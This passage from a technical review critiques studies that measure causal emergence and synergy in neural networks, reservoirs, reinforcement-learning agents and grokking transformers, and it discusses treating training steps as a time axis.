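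Ψ can also rise without exceeding zero, the threshold for emergence. With 500 neurons, the sum that Ψ subtracts can easily be large. If $V$ has three independent components, each with a correlation of 0.99 from one step to the next, it carries 5.9 nats of information about its own future. A correlation of only 0.16 between each neuron and the best prediction of the next $V$ would make the neurons' contributions add up to 6.5 nats, making Ψ negative. Rajpal and Goodman acknowledge that Ψ can be negative in large systems, and they track its change by dividing it by its absolute value at the first epoch. A rise on that scale may be a move from a very negative value to a less negative one. They treat such a move as more emergence, but Ψ also rises when the neurons merely duplicate one another less.

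### How long one step lasts

Even when a network has a built-in time step, the lag depends on how often someone chooses to sample the input. The autocorrelation of the Lorenz system, one of the training systems, falls below $1/e$ (about 37%) in 0.19 units of time, while that of Sprott B, another training system, takes 1.19. Rajpal and Goodman took the same number of samples, $N_\tau$, within this decay time for each system. With $N_\tau=20$, one step lasts 0.0095 units for Lorenz and 0.059 for Sprott B. "Lag 1" is therefore six times longer for Sprott B, but it is the same fraction of each system's timescale. This is a sensible way to compare them, and a similar rule might help with attention heads that change at different speeds.

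Rajpal and Goodman also varied $N_\tau$ to make the task harder, since fewer samples mean a larger change to predict from one sample to the next. Harder tasks ended with a higher normalised Ψ, which they take as a sign that difficult predictions need more emergent summaries. But the harder tasks also have a longer lag, so the comparison changes difficulty and lag together. They could separate the two by comparing Ψ over four steps at $N_\tau=20$ with Ψ over one step at $N_\tau=5$, because both cover the same stretch of the input's time.

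### What Ψ has to do with generalisation

To relate Ψ to performance, Rajpal and Goodman examined its two terms separately, scaling each by its value for the true three-variable system. Error was lower when $V$ predicted itself better. It was also lower when single neurons predicted $V$ better, but this association reversed once the analysis accounted for $V$. They conclude that the best networks have summaries that are predictable as a whole and spread thinly over the neurons.

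The result for $V$ has a simpler explanation. If the bottleneck recovers the true variables, $V$ is those variables in different coordinates, and mutual information does not depend on coordinates. The self-prediction of $V$ is then a property of the system that supplied the input, such as the Lorenz system. A network that recovers the variables well should also predict well, so the two would go together even if emergence played no part. The result for single neurons is more interesting, although it appears only after the adjustment. The analysis also pools familiar and unfamiliar systems, so it concerns prediction error in general more than generalisation to new systems. Rajpal and Goodman say it is unclear whether generalisation requires emergence.

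They looked for the same pattern in recordings from eight rats that learned a maze over eight sessions. For each session, they trained a small network to predict the rat's position and velocity from the firing rates of neurons in the hippocampus or the prefrontal cortex, then computed Ψ for its bottleneck. One time step was 500 milliseconds. In both regions, Ψ fell over the early sessions and rose over the later ones.

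The reservoir and rat results are only loosely parallel, because Ψ rose in the reservoir while the error kept falling, but in the rats Ψ rose before the decoder's error did. The rat analysis also kept only moments when a rat moved faster than 4 centimetres per second. Unless it dropped pairs of states that spanned a pause, some "next" states came much more than half a second after the ones before them. Since Ψ subtracts a term for every neuron, a change in the number of usable neurons between sessions would also change Ψ.

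### A reservoir that feeds itself

Rajpal and Goodman's reservoir always receives the true signal. In *Evolving reservoir computers reveals bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics*, Tolle, Luppi and colleagues (2024) studied reservoirs that run on their own predictions. They gave each reservoir 500 steps of a chaotic signal, then cut the signal off and fed each prediction back in as the next input for 1,000 steps. During those 1,000 steps the network is a closed system, and training changes its dynamics because the trained readout is part of the loop.

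They used the prediction as the macro-variable and the neurons as the parts. An evolutionary algorithm that selected for accurate predictions also raised Ψ, and one that selected for high Ψ also made predictions more accurate. They then tried 4,000 random settings in six environments. The typical success rate among predictions with a positive Ψ was above 80% in every environment. Ψ was often positive, so these results do not depend on how one interprets a less negative value.

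Part of the link between accurate forecasts and positive Ψ may come from reservoirs that settle on a constant output. Their forecasts are wrong, and their Ψ cannot be positive because a constant output carries no information. A reservoir that keeps producing a smooth, varied signal is more likely both to forecast well and to have positive Ψ. Comparing only forecasts that vary by similar amounts would show how much of the link remains.

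### Agents that learn from reward

Unlike a reservoir, an agent influences its own future input. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, receives a reward and adjusts its weights to earn more. Pigozzi and Levin (2026), in *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis*, asked whether emergence inside such agents accompanies learning. They used six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. In each, they trained agents with two learning algorithms and two architectures, ten times per combination. They froze each agent at 21 points in training and recorded ten episodes at each point, for a total of 50,400 episodes.

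At every step of an episode, they recorded 64 activations from the layer that feeds the choice of action. ΦID cannot handle 64 parts, so they split the units into two weakly connected groups, averaged each group and decomposed the information between the two averages at a lag of one step. Their emergence score adds persistent synergy and downward causation. The lag stays within an episode, but if the split changes from one recording to the next, a comparison across training may involve different groups of units.

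Pigozzi and Levin's main result is that emergence "aligns" with reward. They described the emergence series by features such as its trend and variability, reduced these to two dimensions, and found the direction in which reward increases. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the overall change in the series. It was 0.86 to 1.00 in the three simplest environments, 0.35 and 0.49 for two simulated walking robots, and −0.95 in Crafter. When they used the change at each step instead of the overall change, the average alignment was between 0.00 and 0.03.

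High values can easily occur by chance in two dimensions, where two random directions have a cosine above 0.86 or below −0.86 about a third of the time. Pigozzi and Levin found similar results with up to eight dimensions, and their scores were higher than those from random projections, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. But emergence did no better on this test than standard measures such as entropy and autocorrelation, so the result provides little evidence about emergence in particular.

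It is also unclear which time axis the alignment scores describe. The formula runs over the steps of an episode, and one of the features divides the series into intervals of 100 points, far more than the 21 points recorded in training. But the paper's conclusions are about slow changes over the course of learning. Even if an emergence score rises with reward during an episode, it may not rise as the agent learns. The spacing of the 21 recordings is also uncertain, because the paper describes recording every 5,000 steps, which would give about 200 recordings over a run of a million steps.

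### Predicting the final reward

In a more practical test, Pigozzi and Levin examined whether emergence early in training predicts an agent's final reward. They trained a standard statistical model on data from the first 20% of each run. Emergence predicted the final reward better than any single standard measure in all six environments. But all the standard measures together predicted it better than emergence in four environments, equally well in one and worse in one. Adding emergence to them improved the prediction in three environments and made no difference in the other three.

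Emergence seems to help predict the final reward, but not in every case. The comparison omits the most obvious predictor, the agent's reward early in training. Each environment has 40 runs, from two algorithms and two architectures. If the statistical model was fitted to all of them together, a measure could also predict the final reward just by indicating which algorithm trained the agent.

Pigozzi and Levin also report that emergence was almost unrelated to autocorrelation within runs, which counts against the idea that the score only reflects how slowly activity changes. But near 0% of correlations were significant for most measures, and tests at the usual 5% threshold should find about 5% by chance. A rate this low needs an explanation, such as a correction for multiple tests, before readers can rely on it.

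### When the link runs through the world

One of the two architectures has no memory, so its 64 activations $z_t$ depend only on what the agent observes at step $t$. Any relation between $z_t$ and $z_{t+1}$ must therefore come through the environment, either because the environment changes little from one step to the next, as a pendulum does, or because the activations determine an action that changes what the agent observes next.

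Recordings alone cannot show whether a pattern persists because of an agent's actions or by itself in the world. Suppose an agent has two units that copy two sensor bits, and its action is their parity. In one world, the next two sensor bits are random except that their parity matches the agent's action. In another, the parity stays the same by itself and actions have no effect. The recordings are statistically identical, with a Ψ and a persistent synergy of 1 bit in both. Replacing the agent's actions with coin flips distinguishes the two worlds, because Ψ drops to 0 in the first and stays at 1 bit in the second.

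The available actions also limit how much information the network can contribute from one step to the next. LunarLander, one of the six environments, has four possible actions, so the choice of action can pass on at most 2 bits per step. The single word passed on in a language model's token loop is the same kind of bottleneck. Successive activations may share far more than 2 bits, but the rest comes from the environment, because a spacecraft's position and speed change little in one step.

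Measures that take the environment into account do not fully solve the problem. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness*, which builds on work by Bertschinger and colleagues, gives the information flow from an environment $E$ to a system $Y$ as

$$J_t=I(Y_{t+1};E_t\mid Y_t)$$

$J_t$ measures how much the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state once the system's present state is known. *Information Closure Theory of Consciousness* calls a system informationally closed when $J_t$ is zero. Suppose a memoryless agent observes the full state of its world and its activations preserve all of it. The world then adds nothing to the prediction, so $J_t$ is zero and the agent counts as closed, although it retains nothing from one step to the next. The activations also add nothing once the world's state is known, because that state determines them. Since the two predict the agent's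 next state equally well, only an intervention can separate their contributions.

Candadai and Izquierdo (2020), in *Sources of predictive information in dynamical neural networks*, found much the same in simulations. They evolved 100 recurrent networks to generate rhythms that drove an environment, and played the recorded environmental signals to 100 random networks that had no influence on it. Both groups carried similar amounts of information about the next environmental signal. Comparing many trials moment by moment revealed the source of that information only briefly at the start, before network and environment synchronized. After that, either one predicted the signal, so the information was redundant.

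A period without input can reveal memory more directly. In another of their tasks, a network received a cue, then no input for a while, then a second signal to compare with the first. The best evolved network kept information about the cue throughout the gap. A network without memory would lose that information as soon as the input stopped.

The exception is an agent that can store information in its surroundings, as a person does by leaving a note. In *Tracking Information Flow through the Environment* (2004), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv evolved simple controllers that communicate in this way, and used information theory to track both internal and external memory. Such storage belongs to the agent and its environment together. Pigozzi and Levin describe their score as a measure of "selfhood" or agent integration, but for the memoryless architecture it is better described as a property of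 the loop between agent and environment.

Their other architecture adds a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which mixes its previous state with the new input, so one state can affect the next directly. Pigozzi and Levin found no significant difference in alignment between the two architectures, although one might expect a difference if this direct route mattered for emergence. But alignment compares directions of change, so two agents can have equal alignment and very different amounts of emergence. Most of these tasks also let the agent observe positions and speeds directly, so it has little need for memory. A sharper comparison would play the same recorded observations to both networks, so that actions have no influence and only what the GRU retains can carry over from one step to the next.

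### Memory inside one agent

*Perspective Latents as an Architectural Condition for Causal Emergence* (Pae, 2026) measured a memoryless layer and a recurrent layer in the same agent. The agent follows active inference, a theory in which perception and action both serve to reduce prediction error. It moves around a small grid without any reward. A fast layer $z$ encodes the present observation, and a slow GRU layer $g$ accumulates history. A training penalty keeps $g$ smooth.

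Pae used a version of Pigozzi and Levin's code, but the total, $\Phi_r$, sums nine ΦID terms, including transfer between the parts as well as persistent synergy and downward causation. $\Phi_r$ averaged 1.42 for the recurrent layer and 0.011 for the memoryless one. Shuffling the time steps of $g$ reduced its score to 0.009.

Pae notes that the gap is expected when only one layer has memory. This agent's observations are noisy and differ from step to step, so a memoryless layer might score well above zero in a walking robot, whose observations change smoothly. The shuffle shows that the score depends on temporal order, but it destroys both each unit's persistence and any interaction between units, so it can't separate their effects on the score.

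Untrained agents scored 2.98, about twice as much as trained ones. A recurrent layer with random weights therefore produces a high score without training, so a high score is not evidence of learning, and Pae warns against reading the total as a measure of learned integration. This does not contradict Pigozzi and Levin's alignment result, which concerns the direction of change, not the amount.

Pae then looked at how the total was made up:

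| Component of $\Phi_r$ in the recurrent layer | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent synergy | −0.51 | 0.12 |
| Downward causation | 3.41 | 1.22 |
| Terms that start from single parts | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Persistent synergy was positive on average in 9 of 30 untrained agents and 22 of 30 trained ones. When Pae reversed which areas of the grid were noisy, downward causation fell in the trained agents, but persistent synergy hardly changed. In untrained agents, all three components changed. Pae concludes that learning reorganises the recurrent layer, leaving a stable relation at the level of the whole and a more flexible one between the whole and its parts.

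The components could also change simply because each part predicts itself better. Pae does not specify whether the code uses MMI. If it does, two unrelated parts that each predict themselves by $a$ have a total of zero, made up of $2a$ of persistent synergy, $-a$ of downward causation and $-a$ from the remaining terms. More self-prediction would then raise the first component and lower the other two, which matches the observed changes. Pae plans to compare the agents with baselines matched for autocorrelation, which should help settle this.

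Trained agents also come to prefer moving right, towards the less noisy area, so they receive different observations from untrained agents even on the same grid. Pae's comparison therefore includes the effect of where the agents go. Feeding both groups the same recorded sequence of observations and actions would isolate what training changed inside the recurrent layer.

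## Training steps as time

Researchers usually compute a measure separately at each checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the network, and plot the scores in order. Marrow and colleagues did this with EI, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues with synergy ranks in copies of Pythia, and *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* with Ψ. Researchers can instead take the network's state at one training step as the source and its state at a later step as the target, as in the earlier example of two fluctuating weights. Only this second method uses training as the measure's time axis, because shuffling the checkpoints would change the information from one step to the next, whereas scores computed one checkpoint at a time would stay the same and only the curve through them would change.

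### Measuring synergy during grokking

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) tracked synergy between neurons during grokking, a sudden improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. A small transformer often learns its training examples within a few hundred steps but does well on new ones only thousands of steps later (Sivasankar, 2026, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*).

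The task was addition modulo 97, where the answer is the remainder after dividing $a+b$ by 97. There are 9,409 possible pairs, and Clauw and colleagues trained on 40% of them. Their network had one hidden layer of 250 ReLU neurons, and they trained five copies per setting from different random seeds. To measure synergy they used O-information, which Rosas and colleagues introduced in 2019. For $n$ variables $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ it is

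$$\Omega=(n-2)\,H(Z)+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j)-H(Z_{-j})\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $Z$ is all the variables together and $Z_{-j}$ is all of them except $Z_j$. Ω is positive when redundancy outweighs synergy and negative when the reverse is true. It is 1 bit for three copies of one random bit and −1 bit for two random bits and their XOR. Three independent bits have an Ω of 0, so Ω does not count idle units as synergistic, whereas persistent synergy under MMI does. But Ω measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy, so six bits made up of the three copies and a separate XOR triple also score 0, although they contain both.

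At each checkpoint, Clauw and colleagues sorted the 250 neurons into ten groups with similar activations and computed O-information (Ω) for all 1,013 subsets of two to ten groups. They used the highest value as the redundancy score and the lowest, with its sign reversed, as the synergy score, then rescaled both scores to run from 0 to 1. Two variables always have an Ω of 0, so the lowest value is never positive, and a search over so many subsets will nearly always find some synergy. Riedl and Rosas recommend comparing Ω with a random baseline of the same size, but Clauw and colleagues do not describe one.

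The paper estimates the entropies by transforming each variable to follow a bell curve and applying the formula for Gaussian variables, which depends only on correlations between pairs. This method can detect synergy when one unit is roughly the sum of two others. But if every pair of units is independent, the estimate is 0 even when the units are jointly dependent, as with parity. This weakens the paper's argument that pairwise measures cannot capture the interactions behind grokking, because its own estimate uses only pairwise correlations.

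The calculation of O-information (Ω) uses no time lag and involves no earlier or later states. The variation comes from feeding different inputs to one fixed network. The "emergence" in the title is therefore a change across training in a static quantity. This change could accompany causal emergence by the criteria of Rosas and colleagues, which concern the future, but O-information does not measure causal emergence.

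### The phases of training

Clauw and colleagues identify three main phases: feature learning, emergence and decoupling. Two more appear when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is low (0.1 in most of the paper, 0.01 in one passage):

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Results on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | No change reported |
| Emergence | Rises | Falls | Loss peaks |
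| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | Rises | Rises | No change reported |
| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy rises |

In their interpretation, the network first learns simple features separately, then combines them into a sub-network that generalises, and finally removes unnecessary combinations. When they raised weight decay to 2.0, synergy peaked higher, decoupling followed immediately, and the network generalised sooner.

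They also produced grokking without weight decay, by multiplying the starting weights by α = 8 and holding the overall size of the weights constant. Redundancy fell quickly and synergy rose later. This is evidence that the rise in synergy is not just a side effect of weight decay. It doesn't show what the neurons are combining, though, because Ω measures only how their activations depend on one another.

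### Do early synergy peaks predict grokking?

Clauw and colleagues report that a small early peak in synergy preceded grokking at weight decays of 0.1 and 2 and at α = 8. Networks with weight decays of 10 and 50 had lower synergy and did not grok. Networks with α = 1 also did not grok, and neither did those with a larger α, which is 5 in the text but 50 in a figure caption. The correct value is probably 50, because they call it too high and networks with α = 8 grokked. They say the claim needs more models and statistical tests.

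The networks with high weight decay make the prediction look better than it is. In the usual implementation of AdamW, their training algorithm, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the learning rate times the weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.03, this factor is 0.94 for a weight decay of 2, but 0.7 for 10 and −0.5 for 50. A network whose weights all shrink by 30% or change sign at each step may struggle to learn anything, and that could be why it shows no synergy peak. A fairer test would use only networks that memorise their training data, some of which later generalise and some of which don't.

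Even a signal that always comes before grokking may not help to predict it. Sivasankar trained 180 transformers on algebraic tasks and tracked how many hidden units shared the same dominant pattern. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and on average by a wider margin than this signal did. The signal's timing correlated only weakly with the timing of grokking, with a rank correlation of 0.18. Sivasankar has withdrawn the claim that an earlier version of the signal was a causal precursor of grokking. These results concern a different measure, but the timing of a synergy peak would also have to correlate with the timing of grokking for the peak to be a useful predictor.

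To test whether synergy causes generalisation, Clauw and colleagues trained only the neurons that had high synergy during the emergence phase, with all the others set to zero. At weight decay 2.0, this sub-network grokked in fewer epochs than the full network. But in networks with a direct emergent phase, they found no large difference between the synergistic neurons and the rest. The experiment therefore shows that a smaller network can grok, but gives little reason to attribute the grokking to synergy.

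A brief search found no replication or direct rebuttal, but some later results bear on the claim indirectly. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) describes a similar rise and fall of correlations between neurons in a network learning to recognise digits. The neurons became correlated within about 10 iterations, formed an extensive network by about 100, and ended in a smaller, more compact one. If ordinary learning also has this pattern, a rise and fall in coupling is not specific to grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) gives a rival explanation based on how much information the training examples carry. In its experiments on addition modulo 97, networks grokked when trained on 45% of the pairs but not on 40%, although Clauw and colleagues obtained grokking with 40%. Small differences in set-up evidently matter, so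 a predictor needs testing across many set-ups.

### From redundancy to synergy?

Riedl and Rosas conjecture that grokking is a transition from redundancy to synergy. A network can quickly learn from any input that is informative by itself, because adjusting a single weight reduces the loss. When only a combination of inputs is informative, adjusting one weight hardly helps, so training stalls until several weights happen to line up. Modular addition is an extreme case because, over all pairs of inputs, $a$ alone gives no information about the answer, while $a$ and $b$ together give all 6.6 bits.

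A network that has only memorised its examples also needs both numbers to answer, so synergy between the inputs cannot distinguish memorising from generalising. The proposed test therefore uses the hidden layer. Riedl and Rosas would count the conjecture as confirmed if Ω changes from positive to negative during the jump in test accuracy and if penalising synergy delays the jump. They would count it as false if Ω changes smoothly with training accuracy.

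They say that the results of Clauw and colleagues partially support the conjecture. I think the support is weak, because synergy rises before the jump, then falls as test accuracy improves, while redundancy rises. The published curves also cannot show a change of sign, because they plot the extremes of Ω over different subsets, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than the Ω of the whole layer.

The sign of Ω also depends on how many parts the analyst counts. Networks that grok modular addition represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies, as Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023. As a simple model of units that share a frequency, let

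$$z_i=u\cos\varphi_i+v\sin\varphi_i+\text{noise}$$

where $u$ and $v$ are independent Gaussian signals with a variance of 1, the phases $\varphi_i$ are evenly spaced, and the noise has a variance of 0.01. With three units, any two nearly determine the third, and Ω is −1.48 nats. With four it is 0, and with ten it is +11.8 nats. The units do the same thing in each case, so a study that sorted neurons into three groups could report synergy where a study with ten groups reported redundancy. Anyone testing the conjecture would have to fix the groups in advance and repeat the test with other groupings.

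### What the state would have to be

To treat training as time, an analyst first has to choose a state. The weights alone do not determine the next step, because the update also depends on the next batch of examples, the current learning rate, and the running averages AdamW stores of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. If the state leaves these out, the process is not Markovian.

Another option is to record the network's activations on a fixed set of probe inputs. This describes what the network does at each step, but it leaves out even more, because two networks with different weights can have the same activations on the probes and then learn differently.

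The variation must also come from the training process. Lyu, Wu and Du (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Greedy Layer-wise Training for Traffic Sign Recognition*, measured the mutual information between a layer's activations at one epoch and the activations of the fully trained network. They found that early layers of image networks approach their final form sooner than late ones. This compares training steps, but the variation comes from the images shown to both versions of the network. Two networks trained separately would also share information, because both respond to those images. The result shows how similarly two checkpoints distinguish between images, not whether one state of training predicts another.

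### Many runs

A single training run gives only one earlier state and one later state for any pair of steps, so estimating the mutual information between them requires many runs with different starting weights or data orders. *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used 40 runs per task. If $V$ is a summary of 500 weights, Ψ subtracts a sum of 500 mutual informations, one for each weight. With 40 runs, chance correlations alone would make that sum more than 6 nats even if no weight predicted $V$, which could easily hide real emergence. With 4,000 runs, the error would be about 0.06 nats.

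Sharafi, Martin and Hallerberg (2024), in *On the weight dynamics of learning networks*, trained 4,000 networks for each of four combinations of starting weights and activation function. Each network had only nine parameters, which the researchers treated as a nine-dimensional dynamical system. They measured how quickly small changes in the weights grow or shrink during training, and these growth rates could predict the final loss. The study shows that training can serve as a time axis in a very small network, but it does not measure emergence.

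Pooling different runs also groups together neurons that have the same index but may have different roles. Hidden neurons in the same layer are interchangeable before training, so neuron 7 may learn one role in one run and another in the next. It remains the same neuron within each run, so its self-prediction still makes sense. But the synergy between neurons 7 and 8 becomes an average over the different roles they learn. Starting every run from the same weights and changing only the order of the examples would reduce this problem, at least early in training.

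### Learning rates and drift

Most training schedules change the learning rate. In the earlier example of two unconnected weights, a lower learning rate raised persistent synergy under MMI, so a schedule that lowers the rate would make synergy appear to grow.

One remedy is to define the lag as the sum of the learning rates between two states instead of the number of steps. In the example, once the fluctuations have settled, a learning rate ten times lower raises persistent synergy at a lag of one step from 1.66 to 3.92 nats. Over ten of these smaller steps it is 1.70 nats, close to the original value. Sharafi and colleagues similarly equate the learning rate with the time step of their dynamical system.

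Training is also non-stationary because the network improves and does not normally return to its starting state. Comparing the same two steps across many runs avoids pooling early and late training, but runs progress at different speeds. If half the runs have grokked by a given step, many neurons will reflect which half their run belongs to, and this appears as redundancy between the neurons. Lining up the runs by the step at which they grok would remove that difference, but it chooses the earlier state using information from later in training.

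To account for runs that train at different speeds, Hu and colleagues sorted checkpoints into a few hidden states. They summarised each network's weights with 14 statistics, such as their average size, and fitted a model in which training moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities. For addition modulo 113, some runs went directly from the first state to the one with low loss, while slower runs passed through one or two others. All 40 runs on a standard image task took the same path.

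One could compute EI from such a transition table, but the result would depend heavily on how often checkpoints are saved. Suppose training passes through three states in a fixed order, with a 10% chance of moving to the next state at each checkpoint, and stays in the third once it gets there. EI is 1.27 bits from one checkpoint to the next and 0.44 bits over ten checkpoints. EI is higher over the shorter interval simply because the state has had less time to change.

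### The closest existing work

The brief search found no study that applies EI, Ψ or ΦID from one training step to a later one. Some researchers have applied a lagged measure, transfer entropy, to neurons recorded during training. Transfer entropy measures how much one series helps predict another beyond what the second series' own past provides. *Transfer entropy-based feedback improves performance in artificial neural networks* (2017) used it to choose feedback connections. In *Learning in Feedforward Neural Networks Accelerated by Transfer Entropy*, Moldovan, Cataron and Andonie (2021) recorded whether each neuron's activation was above a threshold for each successive training example, and used transfer entropy at a lag of one example to adjust the size of weight updates.

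In these recordings, the input changes along with the weights. If the examples come in random order, each one gives almost no information about the next, so most of the change in a neuron's activity comes from the new input rather than from learning. Moldovan, Caţaron and Andonie (2024), in *Information Plane Analysis Visualization in Deep Learning via Transfer Entropy*, attribute most of the variation in transfer entropy during early training to this shuffling. The 2021 paper defines the measure for stationary processes, but average activations changed so much that they had to keep adjusting the threshold. Fixed probe inputs would remove the variation caused by changing inputs, and comparing many runs at the same steps would avoid the need for stationarity.

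### Learning and computation

Even a well-designed study of this kind would describe how the network learns, not how the trained network computes. Suppose someone copies the final weights into a new, untrained network. The two networks then give the same outputs for every input, and any measure taken across their layers or tokens has the same value in both. Only the original has a training history, so a measure from one training step to the next applies only to it. Two training procedures could also end at the same weights with very different values of Ψ along the way.

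A positive Ψ across training steps would mean that some summary of the weights, such as their average size, predicts its own later values better than the weights do when taken one at a time. Such a summary could help someone forecast a training run or decide when to stop it. But a positive Ψ would not imply that the finished network combines information synergistically when it answers a question.
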